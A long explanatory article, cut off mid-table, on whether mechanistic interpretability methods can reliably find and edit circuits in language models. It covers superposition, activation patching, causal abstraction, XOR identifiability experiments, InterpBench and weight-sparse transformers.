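# Can interpretability methods reliably find and edit the circuits that drive AI model behaviour?

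## What circuits are and what it means to find and edit them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inside of a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. Developers choose a network's layout and how it trains, but nobody writes the procedure by which the finished model completes a sentence or adds two numbers. Training adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that define the model, until the model produces good outputs, and the procedure is encoded in those weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the work to reverse-engineering an engine or a piece of software by splitting it into simpler parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess.

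Many interpretability researchers look for circuits, which are small sets of connected model parts that produce a given behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. Circuits are of interest partly because, if a behaviour depends on only a few parts, an engineer who found them could change that behaviour without changing the rest of the model. This requires both finding the right parts and editing them effectively, and a method can be good at one and poor at the other.

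### One sentence through a transformer

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, like almost every current language model. Given the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it supplies "Mary", as most readers would. Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), and it has become a standard test case for circuit work.

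The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every later part reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. In a small model the vector has hundreds of entries, in a large one tens of thousands. The effect of one layer is, roughly, a sum:

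new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It computes how much weight to give each earlier position and, separately, what to copy from there. At the last position in the example, a few heads that researchers call name movers put most of their weight on "Mary" and copy that name forward. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It computes many weighted sums of the stream, passes each through a function that suppresses negative values, and writes a combination of the results back to the stream. Each of these results is the output of one MLP neuron, and a block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

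After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another formula turns the logits into probabilities, and "Mary" is the most likely next token if its logit is highest. Because the stream is a running sum, each part of the model adds its own term to the final logits, leaving aside a rescaling step. This is why it makes sense to credit an answer to particular parts.

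Activations are the values that a model's parts take when it processes a given prompt. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A model has many parts. In *Interpretability*, a university lecture, Minneker (2026) counts 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and 5,120 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Features and circuits, from images to text

The idea of circuits comes from work on image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Their paper *Zoom In* (2020) proposed that the basic unit of a network is the feature, a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input. A direction is a particular mix of neurons, or sometimes a single neuron. One family of neurons detected curves, with each neuron responding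 to a different orientation. The paper defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, a car detector drew on wheel features at the bottom of its field of view and window features at the top.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" tested curve detectors in seven ways. In the most demanding test, the researchers set all of a curve detector's weights by hand, based on their account of how it worked, and the result closely mimicked the original. They also linked finding circuits to editing them, arguing that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights. They called their general claims speculative and their evidence that the same circuits recur in different networks anecdotal.

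Circuit research moved to language models in December 2021, when Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic analysed transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. They found induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern: if A was followed by B earlier in the text, and A appears again, the head raises the score of B. They reported much less success with MLP blocks. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the IOI behaviour in GPT-2 small to about 26 heads with distinct roles. Such tracing is slow, so in 2023 researchers began to automate it, first with ACDC, a program that repeatedly deletes the connections with the smallest measured effect, and then with faster approximations.

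The meaning of the word "circuit" has changed somewhat. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use it for a sparse selection of parts and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They point out that dividing up the model or scoring the result differently gives a different circuit. The parts are now usually either whole attention heads and MLP blocks or single neurons, and the choice greatly affects how many parts there are. In the models that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using heads and blocks gives between 234 and 1,188 parts per model, while using neurons gives more than 229,000.

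There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The first, any function of the input, is too loose because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature. The second, a property that humans understand, excludes anything a network has learned that humans have not yet discovered. They leaned towards the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, but conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

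### Why single neurons mislead

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues checked that it was not detecting some subtle similarity between them. Polysemantic neurons make circuits harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

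The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts, or features, than it has neurons by overlapping them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are represented by arrows of length 1 on a flat page, 120 degrees apart. When only red is present, the reading is 1 along the red arrow and −0.5 along each of the others. A function that sets negative values to zero then leaves only the correct reading for red. When red and green are present together, the overlap reduces each reading from 1 to 0.5. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

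Elhage and colleagues observed this in a small trained network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, in opposing pairs. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Large models have room for far more features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, adds that rare features are natural candidates to overlap, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others. Editing one neuron may therefore change several unrelated concepts. One attempt to separate the overlapping concepts uses sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite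 activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a part matters by interfering with it and watching the output. In ablation, they switch the part off by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. In activation patching, a more controlled version, they copy a part's activation from one run of the model into another.

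An example with invented numbers shows the steps. The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

1. Clean run. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The difference is +4, in favour of Mary.
2. Corrupted run. The prompt is the same except that Mary now gives the drink, so that John is the right answer. The difference is −2.
3. Patched run. The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one attention head's activation with the value saved from the clean run. The difference rises from −2 to +1.

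The gap between the first two runs is 6, and the patch closed 3 of it, so this head gets a score of 0.5. The researcher can also put the head's corrupted activation into the clean run. Suppose the difference then falls only from +4 to +3, which is one sixth of the gap. Both results can be right. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the first direction tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, the second tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, and neither implies the other.

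Their explanation is based on how parts combine. If an answer needs both A and B, restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not recover the answer, but corrupting either one in a clean run breaks it. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either one recovers the answer and corrupting only one does no harm. Real transformers contain the second arrangement. When researchers ablate a name mover head in the IOI circuit, backup heads that normally contribute little take over part of its job, so the head looks less important than it was. In one set of experiments that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

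They also caution that a patch can only reveal parts that handle the difference between the two prompts. Swapping "The Colosseum is in" for "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts that deal with the landmark, while swapping it for the same words in Italian picks out the parts that track the language. Adding 2 to a logit might raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so they prefer logit differences to probabilities as a measure. A late part can restore the whole answer by itself simply because its clean activation already contains the results of everything computed before it.

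When researchers assemble a circuit from measurements of single parts, they usually assume that each part's effect stays the same when other parts change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one part at a time generally cannot establish this. Suppose that patching a head shifts the logit difference by 0.5. To find out whether the head would still contribute 0.5 after a change to another head upstream, the experimenter has to change both. Kadu and colleagues did this for one link in the IOI circuit, and the effect changed by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run, so the assumption held in that case.

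### Mattering to an answer without storing it

Ablation, or removing a component to see what changes, can show that a behaviour depends on a component without showing that the component determines what the behaviour is. Removing a radio's power supply stops the music, but adjusting the power supply won't make the radio play a different song. The psychologist Richard Gregory made a related point about brain damage in a recording for Web of Stories, an archive of spoken life stories. A radio may howl when someone removes a part, but that doesn't mean the part's job was to suppress howling. Removing the part creates a different machine, in which every other part works under new conditions.

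Patching avoids some of this trouble. Suppose two identical radios are tuned to different stations. Swapping their power supplies changes nothing, so the power supply doesn't explain why they play different songs. Swapping their tuning circuits makes the radios exchange songs. But the tuner only selects a song and doesn't contain it, so altering a verse would require changing the broadcast.

A language model may likewise have parts that store a fact, parts that retrieve it and parts that keep the whole computation running, and all of them can score highly under an intervention. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing, a form of activation patching, did not indicate which layer was best to edit. They concluded that causal tracing addresses a different question from which layer to edit, but did not conclude that the tracing was wrong.

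### Three ways to change what a model does

A weight edit is a permanent change to chosen weights, meant to alter one fact or behaviour. The editor picks a location, for example one MLP block, and calculates a change to its weights that will produce the new output. The best-known kind is the factual edit, which makes a model give a new answer about a person or place.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Minneker describes steering a trait such as honesty by averaging a layer's activations over honest prompts, subtracting the average over deceptive ones, and adding a multiple of the resulting vector to that layer's activations on later prompts. A positive multiple strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it, but the vector acts on every input and often affects unrelated abilities.

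The third way is to train the model further, or fine-tune it, on examples of good answers or on people's preferences between answers, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer specifies the behaviour and an optimisation procedure determines which weights change, so nobody has to know which parts of the model produce the behaviour. Developers already rely on this method, so it is the natural standard of comparison for the other two.

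### What "reliable" means for finding

Researchers most often test a circuit for sufficiency. They ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. If the full model gives a logit difference of 4.0 and the circuit alone gives 3.6, the circuit has recovered 90 per cent. This figure means little without the circuit's size, because the whole model also counts as a circuit and is perfectly faithful. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) therefore proposes tests of different strictness. The strict test requires the circuit and the model to be equally likely to outscore each other on a random input. The lenient test requires only that the circuit be more faithful than, say, 90 per cent of randomly drawn circuits of a chosen size. Another test checks whether the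 circuit contains unnecessary connections.

Testing necessity means doing the reverse, removing the circuit and checking whether the behaviour disappears. Removing any large part of a network harms its performance, so Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size and mix of parts. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of additions right when intact, 80 per cent with the random set removed and 20 per cent with the circuit removed. Necessity is then (80 − 20) / 90, or about 0.67.

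A part that every task needs, as every program on a computer needs the power supply, would pass that test, so Li and Subramani add two more. The first, consistency, is whether the same parts recur across examples of one task. They extract a separate circuit for each example, keep the parts that appear in at least half of them, and calculate how much of a typical example's circuit this common set covers. The second, specificity, is whether removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. If addition loses 70 points when its own circuit is removed and an average of 68 when each of five other tasks' circuits is removed instead, the gap is only 2 points, and the addition circuit consists mostly of parts that other tasks also need. A related measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the total number of distinct parts in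 the two.

It is harder to show that a circuit is unique. A circuit may pass every test so far while a quite different one passes them equally well. This happens whenever a model has two routes to an answer and a search program keeps the first one it reaches. Makou and colleagues argue that discovery programs draw from a set of interchangeable circuits, so two circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation. That is harmless for some purposes, but not for someone who wants to disable a behaviour and has found only one of its two routes.

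The last test is whether the circuit works on new inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the prompts used to produce them. A circuit extracted from sentences about Mary and John should also work with rarer names, other sentence patterns and longer texts, which researchers can confirm only by running it on such inputs.

### What "reliable" means for editing

Imagine an edit meant to make a model place the Colosseum in Vienna.

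| Test | Prompt after the edit | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Success | "The Colosseum is in the city of" | Vienna |
| Rephrasing | "To see the Colosseum, tourists should fly to" | Vienna |
| Consequences | "The country where the Colosseum stands is" | Austria |
| Locality | "The Pantheon is in the city of" | Rome |
| Unnoticed damage | Arithmetic, translation, a long essay | As good as before |
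| Durability | All of the above, after more training or more edits | No change |

An edit that passes only the test in the first row may only have attached a new word to one string of text. The consequences row is the hardest to specify because it is unclear which other facts should change with the edited one, such as whether the model should also say that Romans built the Colosseum. Locality and unnoticed damage overlap, but locality tests cover only the neighbouring facts that the editor thought to list, and the worst damage may be to something nobody listed.

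The same tests apply to edits of behaviour. A change meant to stop a model from flattering its users should work in conversations unlike those the editor tried, and the model should still tell users when their answers are correct. Durability matters because developers keep training their models after an edit, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. Steering has a similar problem because further training can shift the activations for which a researcher computed the vector.

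## Evidence from theory and from small models whose workings are known

When a researcher proposes a circuit for GPT-2, there is no known correct circuit to compare it with. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying small models. Some are so small that a program can try every possible explanation, and others contain a mechanism that a researcher built in. Both kinds of experiment need a definition of a correct explanation, and theorists have mostly started from causal abstraction.

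### Causal abstraction

Under this definition, an explanation consists of an algorithm, which is a short series of steps with named variables, and a mapping that assigns each variable to a place in the network, such as a neuron or a group of neurons. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way that changing the matching activations affects the network's output. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the theory for neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which compares a network to the weather or an economy because each consists of a huge number of small interacting quantities that people hope to describe in coarser terms.

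The usual test is a form of activation patching.

1. Run the algorithm and the network on one input, the source, and save the variable's value and the matching activations.
2. Run both on a second input, the base, but overwrite the variable and the activations with the saved values.
3. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the model's output matches the algorithm's. This test is more demanding than ordinary patching, which only shows that an activation affects the output, because the output has to change in the particular way the algorithm predicts.

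### Two algorithms for XOR in one network

XOR is a function of two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. Its answer is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including these two:

- The OR/AND algorithm works out whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether both are (AND). It answers 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0.
- The either-alone algorithm works out whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1. It answers 1 if either is true.

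The following network, built by hand for illustration, computes XOR with five neurons in two layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero.

First layer: p = max(0, A − B), q = max(0, B − A), r = max(0, A + B − 1)

Second layer: u = max(0, p + q + r), w = max(0, r)

Output: u − w, which counts as 1 if it is above 0.5

| A | B | p | q | r | u | w | Output |
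|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The p and q columns match "only A" and "only B", while u and w match OR and AND. These matches are only correlations, so the next step is to swap values. The base input is A = 1, B = 1, and the source input is A = 1, B = 0. In the either-alone algorithm, copying "only A" from the source changes it from 0 to 1, so the answer should become 1. In the network, setting p to 1 makes u equal to 2 and leaves w at 1, and the output is 1. In the OR/AND algorithm, copying AND from the source changes it from 1 to 0, so the answer should again become 1. In the network, w falls to 0, u stays at 1, and the output is 1.

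With four variables and 16 pairs of inputs for each, there are 64 swaps, and the network matches the algorithm on all of them, so both algorithms score 100 per cent. Anyone who can read all the weights will see how the two algorithms fit together, since the second layer builds OR out of the first layer's results. But a researcher who had thought of only one algorithm would have found a perfect match and had no reason to look for the other.

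Each explanation correctly predicts the effect of some edits. Fixing w at zero turns the network into an OR function, as the OR/AND algorithm predicts. Fixing q at zero makes the network output 1 only when A alone is 1, as the either-alone algorithm predicts.

### How many explanations pass

To find out how common this is in trained networks, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained small networks on XOR and searched them exhaustively. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the accepted standards of proof. The term comes from statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it.

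They searched in both directions that researchers use. They first started with the circuit, deleting parts of the network, keeping every remaining subnetwork that still computed XOR without error, and then looking for logic gates that fit the activations of its neurons. They also started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could represent its variables, accepting only those with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

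In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the first search found 85 circuits. Each could be labelled with logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, giving 45,543 explanations in total. The second search tested only two of the 56 possible formulas for XOR at that depth and found 159 perfect mappings, including at least one for each algorithm.

Other networks gave similar results. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. The true numbers are higher, because Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits and any gate spread over several neurons.

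These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because many of the explanations are near-duplicates. For one circuit, the paper lists all 24 labellings. The first two differ only in the output gate, and the two gates give different results only for a combination of values that no input produces. Few people would call those two different theories of the network. The difference between the OR/AND and either-alone algorithms is harder to dismiss, because they use different intermediate steps.

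The problem could be worse in large models, because a bigger network has room for more routes to the same answer. But a language model also has to do many things with the same parts, which may limit the number of explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number fell, at least up to four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. The earlier layers were too big to search, but any valid circuit there could be joined to any of the 3,209. These experiments prove that the standard tests can fail to pick out a single explanation, but they don't show how often this happens in language models. There is separate evidence that circuits in pretrained models are not unique either.

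Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't narrow the choice to one, since several were often about equally simple. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be needed. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. An engineer who wants to predict or adjust a model might accept having several explanations, but one who has to disable every route to a behaviour would not.

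### When the mapping does the work

In the XOR example, each variable was stored in one neuron. Real networks spread information over many neurons, so Geiger and colleagues allowed the mapping to include a rotation of the activations and looked for the variable in the rotated coordinates. A rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the mapping can be non-linear.

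"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that, with no limit on how a network's activations may be mapped to an algorithm's variables, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof's most important assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, and that setting the activations of any one layer can make the network give any output. The paper argues that both are close to true of real language models.

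Roughly speaking, if every input leaves a distinct trace in the activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the whole input from that trace and compute whatever variable the algorithm calls for. After a swap, it can choose activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The mapping can therefore supply the algorithm itself, even if the model does not implement it.

A proof that such a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so they trained some. In the language-model experiments, they tested Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from throughout training, on finishing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's single variable recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. They tried models from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the 160-million and 410-million models had learned the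 task. But with a nonlinear mapping, the algorithm matched models of every size, and did so perfectly when their weights were still random. A model with random weights has no method for finding indirect objects, so the mapping must have supplied one.

A simpler experiment shows how this could mislead someone trying to locate a computation. The task was to take four items and check whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. With linear mappings, the algorithm matched the network well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which suggests that the equality variables are easier to find early on. With nonlinear mappings, the match no longer dropped in the third layer, so the results no longer pointed to the early layers.

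The obvious reply is to restrict the mapping, and Sutter and colleagues discuss two ways to do so. The first is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, as one would hope from a measure of what the model has learned, whereas an eight-layer nonlinear map had a near-perfect score from the start. The second is to test the mapping on unfamiliar material. When the test sentences used names absent from the mapping's training data, the score was low, which suggests that the mapping had memorised names.

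Both practical defences have gaps. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have been learning the task. Other researchers have found concepts that networks store in nonlinear form, such as values arranged around a circle, and a linear map could miss those. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards the linear view in this case but can't justify it formally. Restricting the mapping also doesn't help with the XOR problem, where there were too many explanations even though the mappings were as simple as possible.

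### Checking every step of an explanation

An explanation can also give the right output while misdescribing how the network computes it. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) treats the network and the explanation as programs divided into the same number of steps. It proposes four conditions, or axioms, that an explanation should meet at every step, and requires a translation in each direction between the network's activations and the explanation's symbols.

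Two axioms require the translated activations after each step to equal what the explanation predicts. The other two require the final answer to stay the same when the researcher replaces the network's activations with the explanation's version. In each pair, one axiom checks a single step, starting from the network's real activations, and the other checks the explanation run from the beginning up to that point. The second check is needed because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 60 per cent of the time.

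The first case study was a two-layer transformer that classifies logical formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. A formula such as "(x or y) and (y or not z)" is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every bracket true. The formulas had ten brackets and up to five variables, and the model classified 99.76 per cent of them correctly. Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the first layer parses the formula into a list of brackets and the second checks assignments by brute force. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, and 34 neurons in the second layer respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the model outputs "satisfiable".

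The paper compares two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simpler one gives each neuron a list of assignments, any of which activates it. The more detailed one uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The error rates below are upper confidence bounds.

| Check | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas with wrongly predicted neuron states | 30.9% | 18.2% |
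| Formulas whose answer changed after substitution | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| The same substitution without boosting the active neurons | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simple lists predicted the neurons' behaviour less accurately but preserved the model's answers better. A researcher who checked only the outputs would therefore have chosen the less accurate description of the model's internals. As the last row indicates, the explanation records which neurons are active but not how strongly. To get the low error rates in the second row, the researchers had to set each active neuron to 2, well above the 0.5 at which they counted it as active.

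The second case study re-examined a well-known result by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who had worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113. This is clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. By their account, the model represents each number as an angle on a circle, at five different speeds of rotation, and combines the angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as

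cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

It then scores each possible answer c by summing cos(speed × (a + b − c)) over the five speeds. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, so the right answer scores highest.

This explanation passed all four axioms with no observed errors, but only under a loose definition of a match. The intermediate results are continuous numbers, and Palumbo and colleagues counted two of them as equal whenever they led to the same final outcome. When they rounded the results of the trigonometric step to one decimal place instead, the explanation failed on every input. It seems to capture what the step achieves but not the exact numbers.

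The full procedure is not feasible for a large language model, because it requires a complete program for the model, or at least for one behaviour. Individual checks take little effort, though, and the gap between the first two rows of the table is a good reason to compare intermediate results wherever a researcher has made a definite claim about them.

### Planting a circuit and looking for it

The methods described so far test an explanation that someone has already proposed. Other methods search for circuits automatically, and to test those, researchers need models whose circuits they already know. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, produces such models. A researcher writes a short program in a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP blocks can do, and Tracr translates it into transformer weights, so the researcher knows the circuit from the program.

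Unlike a trained transformer, a compiled one has mostly zero weights and activations and nothing in superposition, so a search program may do well on it only because the task is easy. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to build models with both realistic weights and a known circuit. They used the compiled models as blueprints and trained ordinary transformers to follow them. During training, they made interchange swaps in both the blueprint and the new model and penalised any difference in output. They also swapped activations in parts of the new model that were supposed to be outside the circuit and penalised any effect. Without this second penalty, the parts outside the circuit ended up influencing the answers.

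The collection has 86 models, one of which follows a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification. Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 models with tasks such as removing repeated words or spotting spam from keywords. They scored each method by how likely it was to rank a randomly chosen connection from the planted circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. This score does not depend on where the ranking is cut off, whereas a count of how often a method returns exactly the planted circuit would.

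ACDC, the deletion program from 2023, did best overall. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of each deletion from gradients (how the output would respond to tiny changes), did badly. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen score for this method about 91 per cent of the time. A refined version, which averages the gradients over several points, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. On one task, ACDC lost to every method except basic edge attribution patching.

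This ranking may partly reflect how the models were made. Training them to match the blueprint perfectly left very small gradients, which puts gradient methods at a disadvantage they might not have in ordinary models. ACDC also tended to do better on the compiled models than on the trained ones, so results from Tracr models alone are probably too optimistic.

The most useful result for reading other circuit research is that even planted circuits can score low on faithfulness. Gupta and colleagues tested each one by setting everything outside it to its average activation. In 7 of the 14 classification models, the circuit alone got more than 90 per cent of answers right, and in the worst it got 63 per cent. On one of the two tasks with numerical answers it scored zero, though this was largely because an answer counted as wrong if it moved by 0.05, and most answers had moved by less than 0.25.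 Since these circuits are right, or as close to right as anyone knows how to make, a low faithfulness score can come from the ablation, which puts the rest of the network into a state it never normally enters.

InterpBench models are tiny, and each does only one thing. Gupta and colleagues present them as a minimum standard, since a method that can't find a circuit in these models is unlikely to find one in a large model. Success is much weaker evidence about how a method will do on large models, because a planted circuit doesn't share its model with unrelated abilities. MIB, a later benchmark, also includes ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown.

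A small model with a known circuit has also exposed a problem with cross-layer transcoders, a tool that researchers apply to large models. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate an MLP block using sparse features, and in a cross-layer transcoder a feature can write its output directly to any later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested these transcoders on a small Boolean model and found that they could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The outputs still matched, but the explanation omitted the intermediate steps. This toy example doesn't show how often that happens in large models.

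### Training models to have small circuits

All the models above learned artificial tasks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on real Python code while forcing almost all of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept across many neurons.

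They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code, for example whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they trained a set of on/off switches to find the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else fixed at its average activation. Compared with ordinary, dense models that were equally good at predicting code, the sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller. (The parts here are much finer than attention heads: single neurons, and single channels of the residual stream or of a head.)

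The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Gao and colleagues report that this circuit and the others were sufficient for their tasks, and also necessary, because removing a circuit's few parts while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

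A second circuit allowed a better kind of test, predicting how the model would behave on new inputs. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model needs to determine how deeply a list is nested. The circuit estimates this by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. The complete model, with nothing removed, made this mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also caused errors. Dense models of similar ability were vulnerable to the same kind of attack, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way, though different mechanisms can share a weakness.

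These were favourable cases, because the researchers chose three circuits that looked simple. They interpreted each by hand, which took about a working day per circuit. More complicated tasks still involved neurons with several functions. Even the quotation-mark circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its four central parts and the rest of the model, so editing those parts could affect more than quotation marks.

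A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability. Making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text, although widening it recovers some of the loss. Gao and colleagues had not got past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect the approach ever to produce a frontier model. In a forum comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the inefficiency "terrible" and describes having to train a special model as a downside that the team accepts to get very clean circuits.

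In February 2026 Jacob Drori repeated the main experiments as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. His post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reports that the main results held up but argues that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computation. This could happen because the on/off switches are trained to find any small set of parts that does the task. With enough parts to choose from, training might assemble a set that the complete model doesn't rely on. Gao and colleagues had themselves warned that setting parts to their average is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would need a stricter one. The objection applies less to the bracket-counting attack, because that attack worked on the complete model.

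A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, but that the same is not true of dense models. This fits the idea that sparsity makes a network's computations easier to separate. It also suggests that editing an ordinary dense model weight by weight would be difficult.

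To interpret ordinary dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They then changed one interpretable channel in the sparse model and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. Altering the quotation-mark channel made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Altering a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are two examples from a four-layer model. The researchers suggest that training a bridge only on a narrow, important set of prompts, such as those involving deception, might be feasible for a frontier model.

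## Circuit-finding experiments in ordinary language models

The most studied case in ordinary language models is how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which they believed was the largest attempt so far to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. Other researchers have since checked, automated and partly revised that work.

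### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. A simple procedure could solve the task by listing the names so far, discarding any that appear twice, and outputting the one left. The researchers set out to show that the model does something close to this.

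They started at the output and worked backwards using path patching, a form of activation patching that follows one route at a time.

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Replace one attention head's output with its value from the second run, but only along the direct route to a chosen destination, such as the final logits. Hold the other heads at their original values along the way.
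3. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

This identified the heads that write the answer directly. The researchers then used the same method to find the heads that feed into those, and repeated the process. They found 26 heads in total, which fell into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
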